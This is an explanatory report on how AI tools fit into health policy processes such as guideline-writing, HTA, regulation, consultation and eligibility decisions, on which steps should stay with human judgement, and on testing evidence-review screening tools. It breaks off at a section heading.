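# AI tools in health policymaking: fitting them into existing processes and keeping human judgement in decisions

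## How health policy is made and where AI tools enter

Health policymaking means setting the rules, guidelines, approvals, budgets and eligibility criteria that govern health care and public health for a population. Health ministries, medicines regulators, guideline bodies and public insurers do most of this work, using committees, written reviews, public consultations and case files designed for people to carry out every step. Many of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with tasks such as sorting research papers, forecasting hospital admissions or drafting summaries. AI that diagnoses or treats patients is a separate subject because it affects one patient at a time, whereas a program that selects the trials a guideline committee will read can affect everyone the guideline covers.

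Most of these bodies aim for evidence-informed policymaking, which systematically and transparently combines research evidence with knowledge of context and values. Research alone rarely settles a policy question. If a trial shows that a vaccine halves hospital admissions, a ministry still has to decide whether to buy the vaccine or hire more midwives with the same money.

### Five routines

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes clinical guidelines, which are recommendations on how to care for people with a given condition. Analysts search for studies, select the relevant ones and summarise them in evidence reviews, and a committee of practitioners and lay members uses the reviews to make recommendations. Under a consultation draft of NICE's guideline manual, the committee has to discuss how it moved from the evidence to each recommendation, including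 how much value it placed on each outcome, and agree on its reasons. The record therefore includes the committee's reasoning as well as the evidence and the recommendation. According to NICE's *Our principles*, an independent committee has to interpret the research because even the best research is never complete.

Health technology assessment (HTA) formally appraises a treatment's benefits, costs and wider effects to advise whether a health system should pay for it. In England this also falls to NICE. The manufacturer submits trial results and a cost model, outside academics critique them, and a committee makes a recommendation to NICE, which publishes the final guidance. According to a consultation draft of NICE's appraisal manual, the committee will not recommend a treatment if its benefits are unproven or if it is a poor use of National Health Service (NHS) money. The record consists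 of committee papers, draft guidance and final guidance. In *Developing the guidance*, NICE reserves the right to use in these documents anything the parties submitted without marking it confidential.

Before a company can sell a medicine, a regulator has to approve it. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company files its laboratory, manufacturing and trial data, and FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists write reviews of them. The agency sometimes asks an outside advisory committee for its opinion. A senior official then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, without considering price, and signs the decision. When the FDA approves a new medicine, it publishes the approval letter, the label and the staff reviews.

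Many health rules, from hospital payment rates to food labels, go through public consultation. A US agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send comments, staff read and sort them, and the agency issues a final rule with a preamble that answers the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored significant comments. British consultations produce a similar written record. The UK government's response to one of them, *NICE's technology appraisal*, contains an evaluation of the responses, the outcome and a breakdown of who replied. NICE consulted on its own appraisal manual in September 2025 and published the comments with its answers that December.

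The last routine applies a policy to individuals. In Medicaid, for example, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, a caseworker or a computer system compares an applicant's income, household, age and disability with the programme's rules. The state then sends a notice with the decision and the reason for it, and the applicant can appeal at a hearing. The case file and the notice are the record. A state handles far more cases than any committee could discuss, so states were using software for this work long before people talked about AI in government.

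### Three phases of policy

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives a more general account in *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper for policymakers, regulators and developers. The paper divides policymaking into three phases and describes the uses and risks of AI in each.

| Phase | What officials do | One use of AI | One risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Define an issue, find its causes, decide how urgent it is | Forecasting outbreaks from past cases, environmental indicators and travel patterns | Groups missing from the data drop out of the priorities |
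| Designing the solution | Gather and appraise evidence, compare options | Simulating caseloads under different vaccination, distancing and travel rules | Measurable goals crowd out goals such as community well-being |
| Achieving impact | Carry out the policy, monitor it, adjust it | Sorting patient feedback and social media posts to gauge public opinion | Small biases pull a programme away from its aims, often without anyone noticing |

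Guideline-writing and HTA belong mostly to the design phase, and eligibility decisions to the last phase. Public consultation falls somewhere between the two, because the rule has been drafted but can still change. WHO expects AI to move policymakers through the whole cycle faster. It is more cautious about other benefits, saying that AI has shown promise in data analysis and modelling but that its broader usefulness "remains uncertain".

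### Three kinds of tool

"AI" covers software that works in very different ways, and officials need different methods to check each kind. The simplest kind applies fixed rules. Programmers translate a policy into instructions, for example that only households below a certain income qualify. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the code can trace how. But if the programmers misread the policy, the software repeats the mistake in every case it handles.

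In statistical prediction, developers instead fit a model to past cases and use it to produce a number for a new one, such as a forecast of admissions or a patient's risk score. Someone has to compare the predictions with what happened, because reading the code will not show whether they are accurate. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which such models fail. One is overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely. A model overfitted to past influenza seasons may forecast badly in a new pandemic, when people behave differently and the virus spreads differently. The other is measuring the wrong thing. A team led by Ziad Obermeyer examined a commercial risk score that used health care costs as a stand-in for health. The US system spends less on Black patients than on White patients, so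 the score made Black patients look healthier than they were.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text, such as summaries, drafts and classifications. The best-known LLM product is ChatGPT. An LLM can work on almost any document, and staff can instruct it in ordinary sentences. Its characteristic fault is fabrication, often called hallucination, which means output that is stated as fact but has no basis, such as a study that does not exist. Fabricated sentences read as smoothly as true ones, and the only sure way to catch them is to check the source.

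Specialists would classify these tools differently, since an LLM is itself a statistical model that learned from data. The distinction is useful to officials because each kind of tool needs different checks. Real systems also combine these kinds of tool. The Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research's *Artificial intelligence for health policy and systems research* (2026) summarises a webinar at which an official from El Salvador's health ministry described AI systems that let administrators query national health databases in plain language. The answer may come from an ordinary database, but it can still be wrong if the system misinterprets the question.

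### Human judgement and related terms

Human judgement in policy work has four parts: framing the question, appraising the evidence, weighing values and fitting a general rule to a particular case. Suppose a ministry is considering offering people over 75 free vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter infection.

- Framing: officials decide whether they want to prevent deaths or to free hospital beds in January, which may call for different programmes.
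- Appraising: a reviewer notices that the main trial enrolled hardly anyone from care homes.
- Weighing values: the minister chooses between the vaccine and dental care for children.
- Fitting the rule to a case: a doctor asks for the vaccine for a 74-year-old with severe lung disease, and someone has to answer.

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide a case on its merits. A caseworker uses it when she accepts a late renewal form from a man who spent the month in intensive care. Fixed-rule software allows only as much discretion as its programmers wrote into it, which is often none.

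A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. At a public insurer, for example, a nurse might have to approve each refusal the software proposes before the letter is sent. Requiring this approval does not guarantee that the nurse exercises judgement. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. A drug reviewer shows this bias if he approves an AI summary that lists no serious side effects when the trial table in front of him lists four.

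Deskilling, which happens more slowly, is the loss of a person's or an institution's ability to do a task after a tool has taken it over. For example, a public health institute that has automated its literature searches for years may find that nobody left on the staff can run one by hand. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. A health minister who defends a vaccine contract before a parliament that can dismiss her is accountable. Software cannot be held accountable because nobody can dismiss or fine it, so a person or organisation involved with it must bear that duty.

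### How far officials already use these tools

For a long time researchers wrote mostly about what AI could do for health policy. Ramezani, Takian and colleagues (2023), in *The application of artificial intelligence in health policy*, searched three databases for work published between 2000 and 2023, found 1,616 articles and kept 90. Topics included disease surveillance platforms, simulations of public health measures and automated reading of news coverage. In one article, researchers used supermarket sales records to estimate the effects of a food tax. Most proposals aimed to improve experts' decisions, and few aimed to replace the experts. The search terms included "machine learning", "big data" and "data mining" but no language models, so the review is best read as a description of the field before ChatGPT. Ramezani and colleagues were also too optimistic in hoping that AI would produce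 policy agendas with fewer political constraints, because choosing which health problem comes first is partly a political decision, however good the data are.

*Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases from 2014 to 2024 in which AI informed decisions by elected officials or governing bodies. Of 13,239 records, seven studies qualified, all on COVID-19. The review distinguishes AI that analyses data for people to interpret from AI that recommends a specific action. In three studies, the AI only supplied information, and the studies recorded little about what officials did with it. Two reported a more direct link between recommendations and policy, and two described both the analysis and how it informed policy.

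Even direct links between AI tools and policy can be weak. In Canada, software screened the many vaccine papers being published to build a library for the National Advisory Committee on Immunization, which issues vaccine guidance. That surely helped the committee work faster, but sorting papers is quite different from recommending who should have a booster.

It is difficult to find out whether policymakers use AI by asking them. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers' Adoption of AI*, Crowley, Wright and colleagues (2026) interviewed state legislators and also built and tested an AI tool. Between August 2024 and July 2025 they interviewed 45 legislators from 30 US states by video, for 15 to 30 minutes each, with a response rate of 68 percent. Eight legislators said they used AI in their legislative work, 21 said they did not, and 16 preferred not to say. (The paper gives the eight as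 21 percent, but 8 of 45 is 18 percent.) The share who used AI could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of those 16 did, to 53 percent, if all of them did.

The range is wide, and the legislators' silence is arguably the more interesting result. Crowley and colleagues suggest that legislators may have worried about public perception or been unsure of their institution's rules. The sample is small, the answers are self-reported, and state legislators are not health officials, although they vote on health budgets. The interviews also ended more than a year ago, so the figures are probably too low for late 2026.

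For the other half of the study, the team used an OpenAI language model to build a chat assistant for a database of evaluated social and health programmes. They designed it to return only material from that database, to limit fabrication. After its public launch in October 2024, 35 percent of queries were about substance use prevention and 15 percent were about health care and public health. Users said they used it to prepare budget hearings and draft talking points, and that it saved time, but nobody has yet measured whether it changed a decision.

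Government inventories give larger but cruder numbers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counted 163 AI use cases in 2023 and 271 in 2024. The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026) puts the figure for fiscal 2025 at around 450, most of them in categories that HHS does not treat as high-impact. HHS oversees the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public insurance programmes. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* cites an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, which found that growth was fastest at the FDA, at 148 percent in a year, compared with 87 percent at the CDC and 78 percent at CMS.

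A use case in an inventory may be little more than a plan. Only 104 of the 271 entries for 2024 were in the stage that HHS calls operation and maintenance. The news site FedScoop noted that the 2025 list lacks a unique identifier for each entry, which makes it hard to follow a tool from one year to the next. A count also gives a pilot with a handful of users the same weight as a program open to all staff. HHS reports in its AI strategy that it made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department, and it plans to use AI to speed up drug approvals, grant review and decisions on insurance claims. The FDA also has its own language-model assistant, Elsa.

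AI has more specialised uses in HTA. *Global Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, an analysis of 37 publications from nine agencies, found AI mainly in literature reviews, study screening, data extraction, economic modelling and the processing of routine health data. *Current and Future Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by European Payers*, by Coste, Sigurðardóttir and colleagues, surveyed 15 healthcare payers in five countries, and 13 thought that AI could effectively enhance HTA decisions. The survey included only payers who claimed expertise in the subject, so it offers only limited evidence of goodwill among those already interested.

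### Two worries

A practical worry is that an AI tool may not fit existing procedures. An HTA committee, for example, has to publish reasons for its decisions, and software that ranks treatments without explaining the ranking gives it none to publish. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues argue that AI in public health needs close alignment with existing processes, and they point to staff who lack the necessary skills and data scattered across many organisations. WHO advises officials to start from what each phase of policy requires, rather than retrofit current AI applications to existing workflows.

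These two pieces of advice are not fully compatible, and the experience of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health suggests that in practice both the tool and the procedure change. During the pandemic the institute began using machine learning in its systematic reviews, structured summaries of all the studies on a question. Heather Ames, a senior researcher there, told the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research webinar that changes in how the work was organised were more striking than the change in speed. Review stages that used to follow one another began to overlap, teams worked in parallel, and because timelines shifted, the institute had to communicate differently with the bodies that commission its reviews. Managers had given staff protected time to experiment and accepted that some experiments would fail. An institute that bought the same software without giving staff that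 time might well get a worse result.

The other worry is that people will keep following the procedure but stop making the decisions themselves. *Do ChatGPT and Other Artificial Intelligence Bots Have Applications in Health Policy-Making?* (Morita, Abhari and Kaur, 2023) raised this early, when the uses it described were, by its own account, only potential. It listed a reduced role for human decision-making among the threats, and deskilling among the further concerns. WHO now makes a similar point about institutions, warning that officials who over-rely on automated systems may lose the capacity for independent judgement, and with it the ability to challenge what the systems produce.

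The legislators in the study by Crowley and colleagues would probably say this does not describe them. They spoke of AI as a research aid whose output still needs human judgement. They were no doubt sincere, but the worry is about what people do after a year of mostly correct summaries, and interviews about attitudes cannot settle that. Staffing also matters, because an agency with fewer staff has fewer hours to check what its tools produce. Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health, the research arm of HHS, went from 82 AI use cases to 124 in a year while losing more than 4,000 employees. The article does not claim that the tools replaced the people.

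If AI tools replaced human judgement in health policymaking, an outsider would find it hard to tell. The committee would still meet, the official would still sign, and the file would still contain reasons. Until recently, written reasons were fairly good evidence that somebody had reasoned, because there was no other way to produce them. An LLM can now write a rationale in seconds for a recommendation that nobody has thought through. Fitting the tools into existing processes may even make this problem worse, since staff have fewer occasions to question a tool that fits easily into their routine.

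## Deciding which steps a tool may do and which need a person

Before installing an AI tool, a health body that wants people to keep making its decisions has to choose which parts of the work to hand over. WHO recommends "augmentation over automation", which means using AI to support human deliberation without replacing it. Officials should treat the software's output as provisional and keep for themselves any task that involves moral judgement or engagement with the people affected. This advice is hard to disagree with, partly because a vendor can describe almost any product as support, so it only becomes useful once somebody applies it to particular steps.

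### Four questions to ask of each step

The health body first lists the steps in a policy process in the order staff carry them out. It then asks four questions about each step.

- Can someone check the output against a source? A reviewer can compare a number of deaths with the trial report it came from. No document can confirm that a programme is worth its cost.
- Can the body reverse an error? Staff can correct a draft in an afternoon, but nobody can undo an operation on a healthy person.
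- Does the step weigh values? It does if two well-informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do.
- Does the law require a named person or body to decide? The answer differs between countries, and often between two decisions of the same ministry.

If the law names a decision-maker, or if the step weighs values, a person decides and the tool may only prepare material. For every other step, the tool's freedom depends on whether staff can check its output and undo its mistakes. If they can do both, the tool can do the work while a person inspects samples. If they can check the output but not undo mistakes, someone should check every output before it takes effect. If they can undo mistakes but would struggle to spot them, the tool should run alongside human staff for a while so that the organisation can compare results. If they can neither check the output reliably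 nor undo mistakes, a person should do the step, even if it is dull and technical.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, raise similar concerns using principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to another that it cannot fully supervise. They identify three difficulties in delegating to AI: officials may be unable to understand its decisions, take the work back, or give people a way to challenge the result. If staff lose the skills to do the work themselves, an agency may be unable to stop using a tool even if it can correct every error the tool makes. So reversal is worth considering both for each step and for the whole chain of steps the agency plans to hand over.

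### A screening programme, step by step

Suppose a national committee has to decide whether the health service should fund CT scans for current and former smokers, to find lung cancer early. Scans can reveal tumours while surgeons can still remove them. They also raise false alarms, and they find some tumours that would never have caused any trouble, so some people have surgery for nothing. The table puts the four questions to each step of the committee's work. (Reviewers call the sorting of research papers "screening" too; the table calls it sifting.)

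| Step | Can staff check it against a source? | Can they reverse an error? | Does it weigh values? | Does the law name who decides? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | No | Yes, at a cost | Yes | Sometimes | Committee; a tool may list the questions earlier reviews asked |
| Search | Partly, by looking for known studies | Until the decision | Slightly | No | Tool, with a librarian's check |
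| Sift papers | Inclusions easily, exclusions only by rereading | Until the decision | Little, under settled criteria | No | Tool, after a period alongside human reviewers |
| Extract data | Yes | Until the decision | Little, under settled outcomes | No | Tool; a reviewer compares figures with the papers |
| Model costs | The sums, but not the assumptions | Until the decision | Yes | Rarely | Committee sets the assumptions; software calculates |
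| Consult | Summaries, against the replies | Partly, as people may not reply twice | Yes | Often | Tool sorts replies; people meet the public and answer them |
| Weigh | No | Until the decision | Yes | Usually | Committee |
| Decide | No | With difficulty once scanning starts | Yes | Usually | The body that the law names |
| Give reasons | Partly, against the minutes | Until publication | Yes | Often | Committee members; a tool may check references |

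Sifting is less safe to hand over than it looks, because software can reject a relevant paper without anyone noticing. A reviewer will see and discard any irrelevant paper the software lets in, but won't see the one trial that recorded deaths from unnecessary surgery if the software rejects it. The committee could reverse that mistake at any time before its decision, but only if someone noticed it. Accuracy testing has to establish how often a particular tool makes such mistakes before a committee relies on it.

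By this test, several steps have one part that a tool may do and another that needs a person. Modelling costs is partly arithmetic, which software does better than people, and partly a set of assumptions that no source can confirm. When a committee gives its reasons, a tool can check that every reference in the statement exists and supports the sentence it follows. The tool should not supply the reasons, because a committee that reads a fluent rationale before it has finished arguing may simply adopt it.

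### Value choices inside technical steps

The most important of these assumptions is the outcome measure, the quantity that the model adds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the budget covers scans for only one age group. Scanning people in their seventies would prevent 30 deaths and give each person saved an average of six more years, or 180 years in total. Scanning people in their late fifties would prevent 20 deaths and give each person saved an average of 15 more years, or 300 in total. The model will recommend the older group if it is set to minimise deaths and the younger group if it is set to maximise years of life. The arithmetic is correct either way, so the analyst who chooses the measure largely decides who gets the scans.

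Health economists often also adjust for quality of life, counting a year in poor health as less than a full year, so the model values a year gained by someone with chronic lung disease less than one gained by someone in good health. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2023), in *Attributes That Influence Human Decision-Making in Complex Health Services*, note that measures of cost-effectiveness can conflict with what individual patients and clinicians prefer, and can make care less equitable. People also make choices that are easier to miss, such as how many years ahead the model looks and how much less a benefit counts if it arrives in 2045. If the extraction form has no column for false alarms, the evidence that reaches the committee will omit the programme's main harm.

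The same problem arose in COVID-19 vaccination. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, point out that a vaccination plan could aim for fewer infections, fewer deaths or a quick return to normal life, and that software would rank people differently for each. One of the two flawed formulas they describe set priorities for the first doses at Stanford Medical Center in December 2020. It included employees' ages but not their exposure to COVID-19 patients. Front-line staff tend to be in the middle of the age range, so the formula gave priority to only a few front-line physicians and favoured administrators and doctors who were working from home.

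In Bavaria a few months later, software ranked people for appointments by age. It gave medical staff and others under 80 who qualified for reasons other than age a random score between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old scored 80, so about 95 percent of these younger people ranked higher. Whoever decided to use random scores may well have thought of them as filler. Few 80-year-olds got an appointment, and staff had to manually contact the people the software had passed over.

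A committee can catch choices like these by asking the modeller to list every setting that would change the recommendation if altered. Members then vote on those settings before they see any results, so they aren't tempted to prefer whichever setting gives the answer they wanted.

### The argument for keeping value judgements human

The argument that people must do the value-laden steps themselves has four premises:

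1. Some steps turn on how much weight to give to competing goods, and evidence does not supply the weights.
2. People who lose out have reason to accept the result only if it came from a procedure that they could influence and that others carried out on their behalf.
3. Somebody has to be accountable for the weighing.
4. Weighing well takes knowledge of local circumstances that datasets do not contain.

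It follows, supporters say, that people have to do the weighing, and that approving a machine's version of it is not enough.

The example of the two age groups makes the premise about weights hard to dispute. A 2023 review by Doreswamy and Horstmanshof summarises Greenhalgh and Russell's argument that a purely evidence-based framework cannot properly handle health policy options, because the merits of those options so often depend on values and context.

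The premise about procedure concerns legitimacy. WHO warns that delegating decisions to AI can limit public participation and concentrate power in technocratic processes. Health policy was already fairly technocratic, though. Smokers do not elect the members of a screening committee, but they can read a draft, send in comments and perhaps sit as a lay member. The premise is therefore a good reason to protect those routes, but a weaker reason to forbid a tool whose weights the committee has published and put out to consultation.

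Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Generative AI Decision-Making Attributes in Complex Health Services*, conclude that generative AI (software that produces new content, such as language models) cannot take responsibility for what it produces. Washington, in *Sense making and making sense*, holds that officials must answer for their advice whether or not AI helped them with it. But ministers often answer for calculations they did not do, so accountability alone does not show that a person must make the value judgements. That also requires the claim that nobody can honestly explain a value judgement without having thought it through, which seems right. If a patients' group asks why the younger smokers got the scans and the chair replies that the software maximises life-years, the chair has explained how the software works but not why life-years should count for more than lives.

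There is less evidence for the premise about context. For their 2023 review, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof searched the literature from 1976 to 2022 for human attributes that influence decisions in health policy and regulation. They found 45 attributes in eight relevant papers. Rationality appeared in seven of the papers, expertise in five, and morality and the ability to apply knowledge gained from experience in four each. The 2025 review did the same for generative AI, with 21 articles from 2023 and early 2024. Learning came up 21 times, understanding 18 times and bias 14 times.

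The counts in the two lists reflect what authors chose to write about, not how well people or AI make decisions, so they don't show that people bring morality and machines bring pattern recognition. Fabrication, for example, appears once in the AI list, but that doesn't make it a minor problem. The AI articles also predate much more capable models. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2022), in *Human Decision-making in an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Future in Health*, planned to follow the reviews with a formal comparison and a simulation in which human and AI decision-makers interact, which would come closer to showing how well each decides.

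People's advantage in local knowledge may also shrink, because staff can write down much of what they know and give it to a language model. The advantage will last longest for things nobody has written down, such as why people in one town stopped trusting the mobile clinic after it lost their results. Legitimacy and accountability would still matter even if a model had complete information about the town, so the case for keeping a person in these decisions depends mostly on them.

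### The case for giving tools more of the work

Supporters of wider AI use can accept most of this and still ask how well people do the weighing now. According to the same 2023 review, people stick with failing projects because they have already spent money on them, copy what others are doing, and overestimate rare dangers while underestimating common ones. A committee may fund one programme after hearing a moving account from a young patient, then reject another with the same costs and benefits. Software that applies the same weights to both programmes would treat them alike.

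Public opinion can make matters worse. Before their experiment, Lünich and Kieslich asked German respondents how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09, although the researchers name both groups as particularly vulnerable to infection. A committee worried about press coverage might well put prisoners last, even though a formula based only on infection risk would not.

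People are also slow. *Definitions, digital, and distance*, an essay by Freeguard for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, cites an estimate that a public consultation with 30,000 responses keeps about 25 analysts busy for three months, or more than six years of work for one person. If the lung scans do save lives, people may die because of each month's delay while analysts read responses.

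These serious points refute any claim that people should do every step, but they give less support for letting a tool set the weights. The final vote takes an afternoon. Most of the delay comes from reading, sifting and sorting, which a tool may already do under supervision according to the four questions.

The claim about consistency holds for fixed rules but is doubtful for language models, which, according to articles in the 2025 review, adapt their answers to the user's input and lean towards socially desirable responses. A model might rate two equally good programmes differently because one application was better written. A fixed rule, if flawed, repeats the flaw in every case it applies to, as happened with the 80-year-olds in Bavaria. If developers base the tool's weights on past decisions, it will also reproduce the favouritism it was meant to remove.

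A committee can get much of the benefit of an AI tool by using it to check draft decisions. The software could compare a draft with the committee's earlier decisions and list the cases where similar facts led to a different result. The members would still use their own judgement, but they would have to change the draft or explain the difference, which would leave less room for arbitrary decisions.

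### What citizens accept

If the argument depends so heavily on legitimacy, it matters whether citizens object to AI in policy decisions. Researchers have tested this by describing decisions to people and varying who or what makes them.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people online about three ways of setting the European Union's annual budget: politicians decide, as they do now; an AI system decides alone; or politicians choose among options that an AI system suggests. Respondents tended to see the system deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as the existing one for its process and results, but thought it less democratic. That reservation is reasonable, because whoever draws up the options makes part of the decision. It is a reason for a screening committee to have people set the scope, even if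 members make the final choice.

British respondents had similar preferences in three studies by Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024), published as *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI to advise but not decide, and to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They were more willing to accept AI on issues that were not ideologically charged.

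The experiment closest to health policy gave a different result. In spring 2021, while Germany was still rationing COVID-19 vaccine, Lünich and Kieslich told 1,602 people that either the country's standing vaccination commission or an algorithm had drawn up a plan to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. Respondents rated the decision about two-thirds of a point less legitimate, on a five-point scale, when prisoners came first. The researchers found no sign that it mattered who had decided, and trust in the decision-maker did not soften the reaction.

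The two German-led experiments may be more consistent than they seem. People who hear only about a procedure have to judge it, whereas people who know who gets the vaccine may think about little else. If so, a health ministry that hands a decision to software is unlikely to avoid the anger of those who lose out. The result also shows that public opinion is a limited test of fairness, because respondents called a decision less legitimate when it favoured an unpopular group at high risk.

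Wuttke and colleagues tested how people respond when they learn more about delegating government work to AI. They gave 1,198 people in the UK short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and bail assessments, done either by officials or by AI with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also included a paragraph on a risk: that the government could no longer manage without AI, that people could not effectively contest its decisions, or that its workings were opaque. Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. With any of the risks added, trust fell below the level for human officials. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and roughly two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

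Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support that fades as people learn what they have given up. The experiment could only imitate the passage of time by giving people more information, so it is better evidence of how people respond to warnings than of how their support will change over time. The comparison was also uneven, because no version added a paragraph about tired or prejudiced officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study of public-sector hiring which suggests that this omission matters. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, says people may start to question whether human decision-making is always best once AI becomes a conceivable alternative.

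Reassuring the public in general terms seems to achieve little. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed citizens' trust or their support for a policy. Letting people hear from one another may do more. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences next to predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions they had opposed, those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate. The sample is small, but the finding is relevant to the screening committee's consultation, where smokers who fear a diagnosis and taxpayers who resent the bill rarely hear each other's reasons.

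None of these studies was about a screening programme, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* warns that such findings do not easily carry over to other times, places and contexts. However, the budget experiment and the British studies both favour having AI advise rather than decide. That supports keeping the committee in charge of the weighing, provided its members actually do it.

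### Adding a tool or redesigning the workflow

Once a health body knows which steps a tool may do, it can add the tool to the existing workflow or redesign the workflow around it. Freeguard compares this choice with the history of government websites, where digitisation meant putting existing forms online and transformation meant rethinking the service. For example, officials realised that cameras could check number plates against a register, so drivers no longer needed a paper tax disc in the windscreen.

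As a small change, the screening committee could have software sift the papers for the review it already carries out every three years. A redesign might replace the three-year cycle with weekly software searches. A reviewer would verify each new trial, and the committee would reopen the question whenever a result could change its answer. WHO recommends this kind of continuously updated review, which it calls a living evidence workflow. The committee would have to agree in advance how large a benefit would change its mind, a value judgement it could put off under the three-year cycle.

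WHO advises against retrofitting AI tools to existing processes because this can overlook what a particular phase of policymaking needs. It suggests software that scans for emerging issues when officials set the agenda, models that estimate cause and effect when they appraise options, and dashboards when they carry out the policy. Retrofitting can also preserve a step that never worked well. Freeguard asks whether using AI to read consultation responses faster is enough if the consultation process is broken.

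There is still a good case for small additions. The committee keeps its existing safeguards, including published drafts and lay members. Staff can compare the new results with the old ones and return to the old process if the tool disappoints. Washington argues that mapping AI onto the frameworks policy staff already use makes their training more relevant. Freeguard concedes that modest changes can be hugely valuable, such as a shorter, less intimidating form for benefit claimants. He also warns that AI systems often embed the past, so an ambitious redesign may be less new than it looks. WHO has doubts about retrofitting workflows, but it also wants governments to adapt existing rules for evidence and for AI before they invent new ones.

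The four questions also help in choosing between adding a tool to the existing process and redesigning the process around it. Where staff can check a step and reverse its errors, a small addition is easy to try, and the organisation learns about the tool by using it. Redesign makes more sense once the tool has moved the bottleneck to another step. If sifting used to take four months and now takes a week, but the committee still meets twice a year, smokers will not get their scans any sooner. The committee might then meet more often, or use the time saved to hear from patients. WHO advises a structured appraisal before any tool goes into use, which may include a rating of its technical maturity, an algorithmic impact assessment (a structured review of how the system could affect people and services) and a pilot. The pilot matters most for a redesign, because the old process will no longer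 be running for comparison.

The body should work out the steps before the staffing. Washington reports that the New Zealand government plans to cut nearly 9,000 public servants and replace them with AI, but has struggled to say which functions the AI will take over. She recommends making decision rights explicit for both AI and people. The screening committee could do this on a single page that lists each step, who or what carries it out, and who can overrule the result. If nobody can say who may overrule the result of a step, the committee is not ready to hand that step over to a tool.

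## Testing a tool on evidence reviews before it informs guidelines and coverage advice

Most of the steps a health body might hand to a tool are part of a systematic review. Reviewers write the question and methods into a protocol, search databases, and screen the records they find, first by title and abstract and then by full text. They extract the results, rate each study's risk of bias, and often combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across studies. A guideline committee receives the averages with a rating of how far to trust them. In health technology assessment, the same averages go into the cost model, so a mistyped death rate can change the estimated cost per year of life gained.

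Evidence reviews in medicine usually take 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. The article reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were frequently outdated by the time they came out.

Software now exists for every task in an evidence review. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* lists older machine-learning products such as Rayyan and Covidence for screening and extraction, Deduklick for removing duplicate records and RobotReviewer for rating bias. Language models can attempt all of these tasks and also draft the text. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a chain of language-model agents that takes a review through to a finished manuscript, with people making decisions along the way. Its developers acknowledge they have so far only "described an architecture that could work". Researchers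 have tested these tools far more on screening than on drafting.

### Recall and specificity

Recall and specificity measure how well a tool screens records. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects.

Suppose the committee considering lung scans runs a search that returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. A tool with 95 percent recall keeps 190 of the relevant records. With 80 percent specificity, it rejects 7,840 of the 9,800 irrelevant records and keeps 1,960. Reviewers then read 2,150 records instead of 10,000, but miss 10 relevant ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a tool that rejected all 10,000 records would be right about 98 percent of them.

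The committee then needs to check whether those 10 studies would change the recommendation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trials the tool kept enrolled 50,000 people and found 20 percent fewer deaths from lung cancer. If the tool missed a trial of 500 people that found no benefit, adding it back would lower the average to 19.8 percent, which wouldn't change any committee member's vote. If the missing trial had 30,000 participants, the average would fall to 12.5 percent, which might change some votes. (Real meta-analyses weight studies by precision rather than by headcount, but large trials usually still count for most.) Evidence on harms is more vulnerable to a missed trial. A dozen trials may report deaths while only two report unnecessary surgery, so missing one of those two would remove half the committee's trial evidence on the programme's main drawback.

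Reading a random sample of the rejected records is an unreliable way to find out what a tool missed. Only 10 of the 7,850 rejected records are relevant, so a reviewer who reads 500 has a slightly better than even chance of finding none and wrongly concluding that the tool missed nothing. When a committee updates an old review, it can instead check whether the tool finds the studies that the earlier version included. This works less well for language models, which may have seen the published review in training. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair list this kind of data contamination among the concerns about such tools.

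### The otto-SR study

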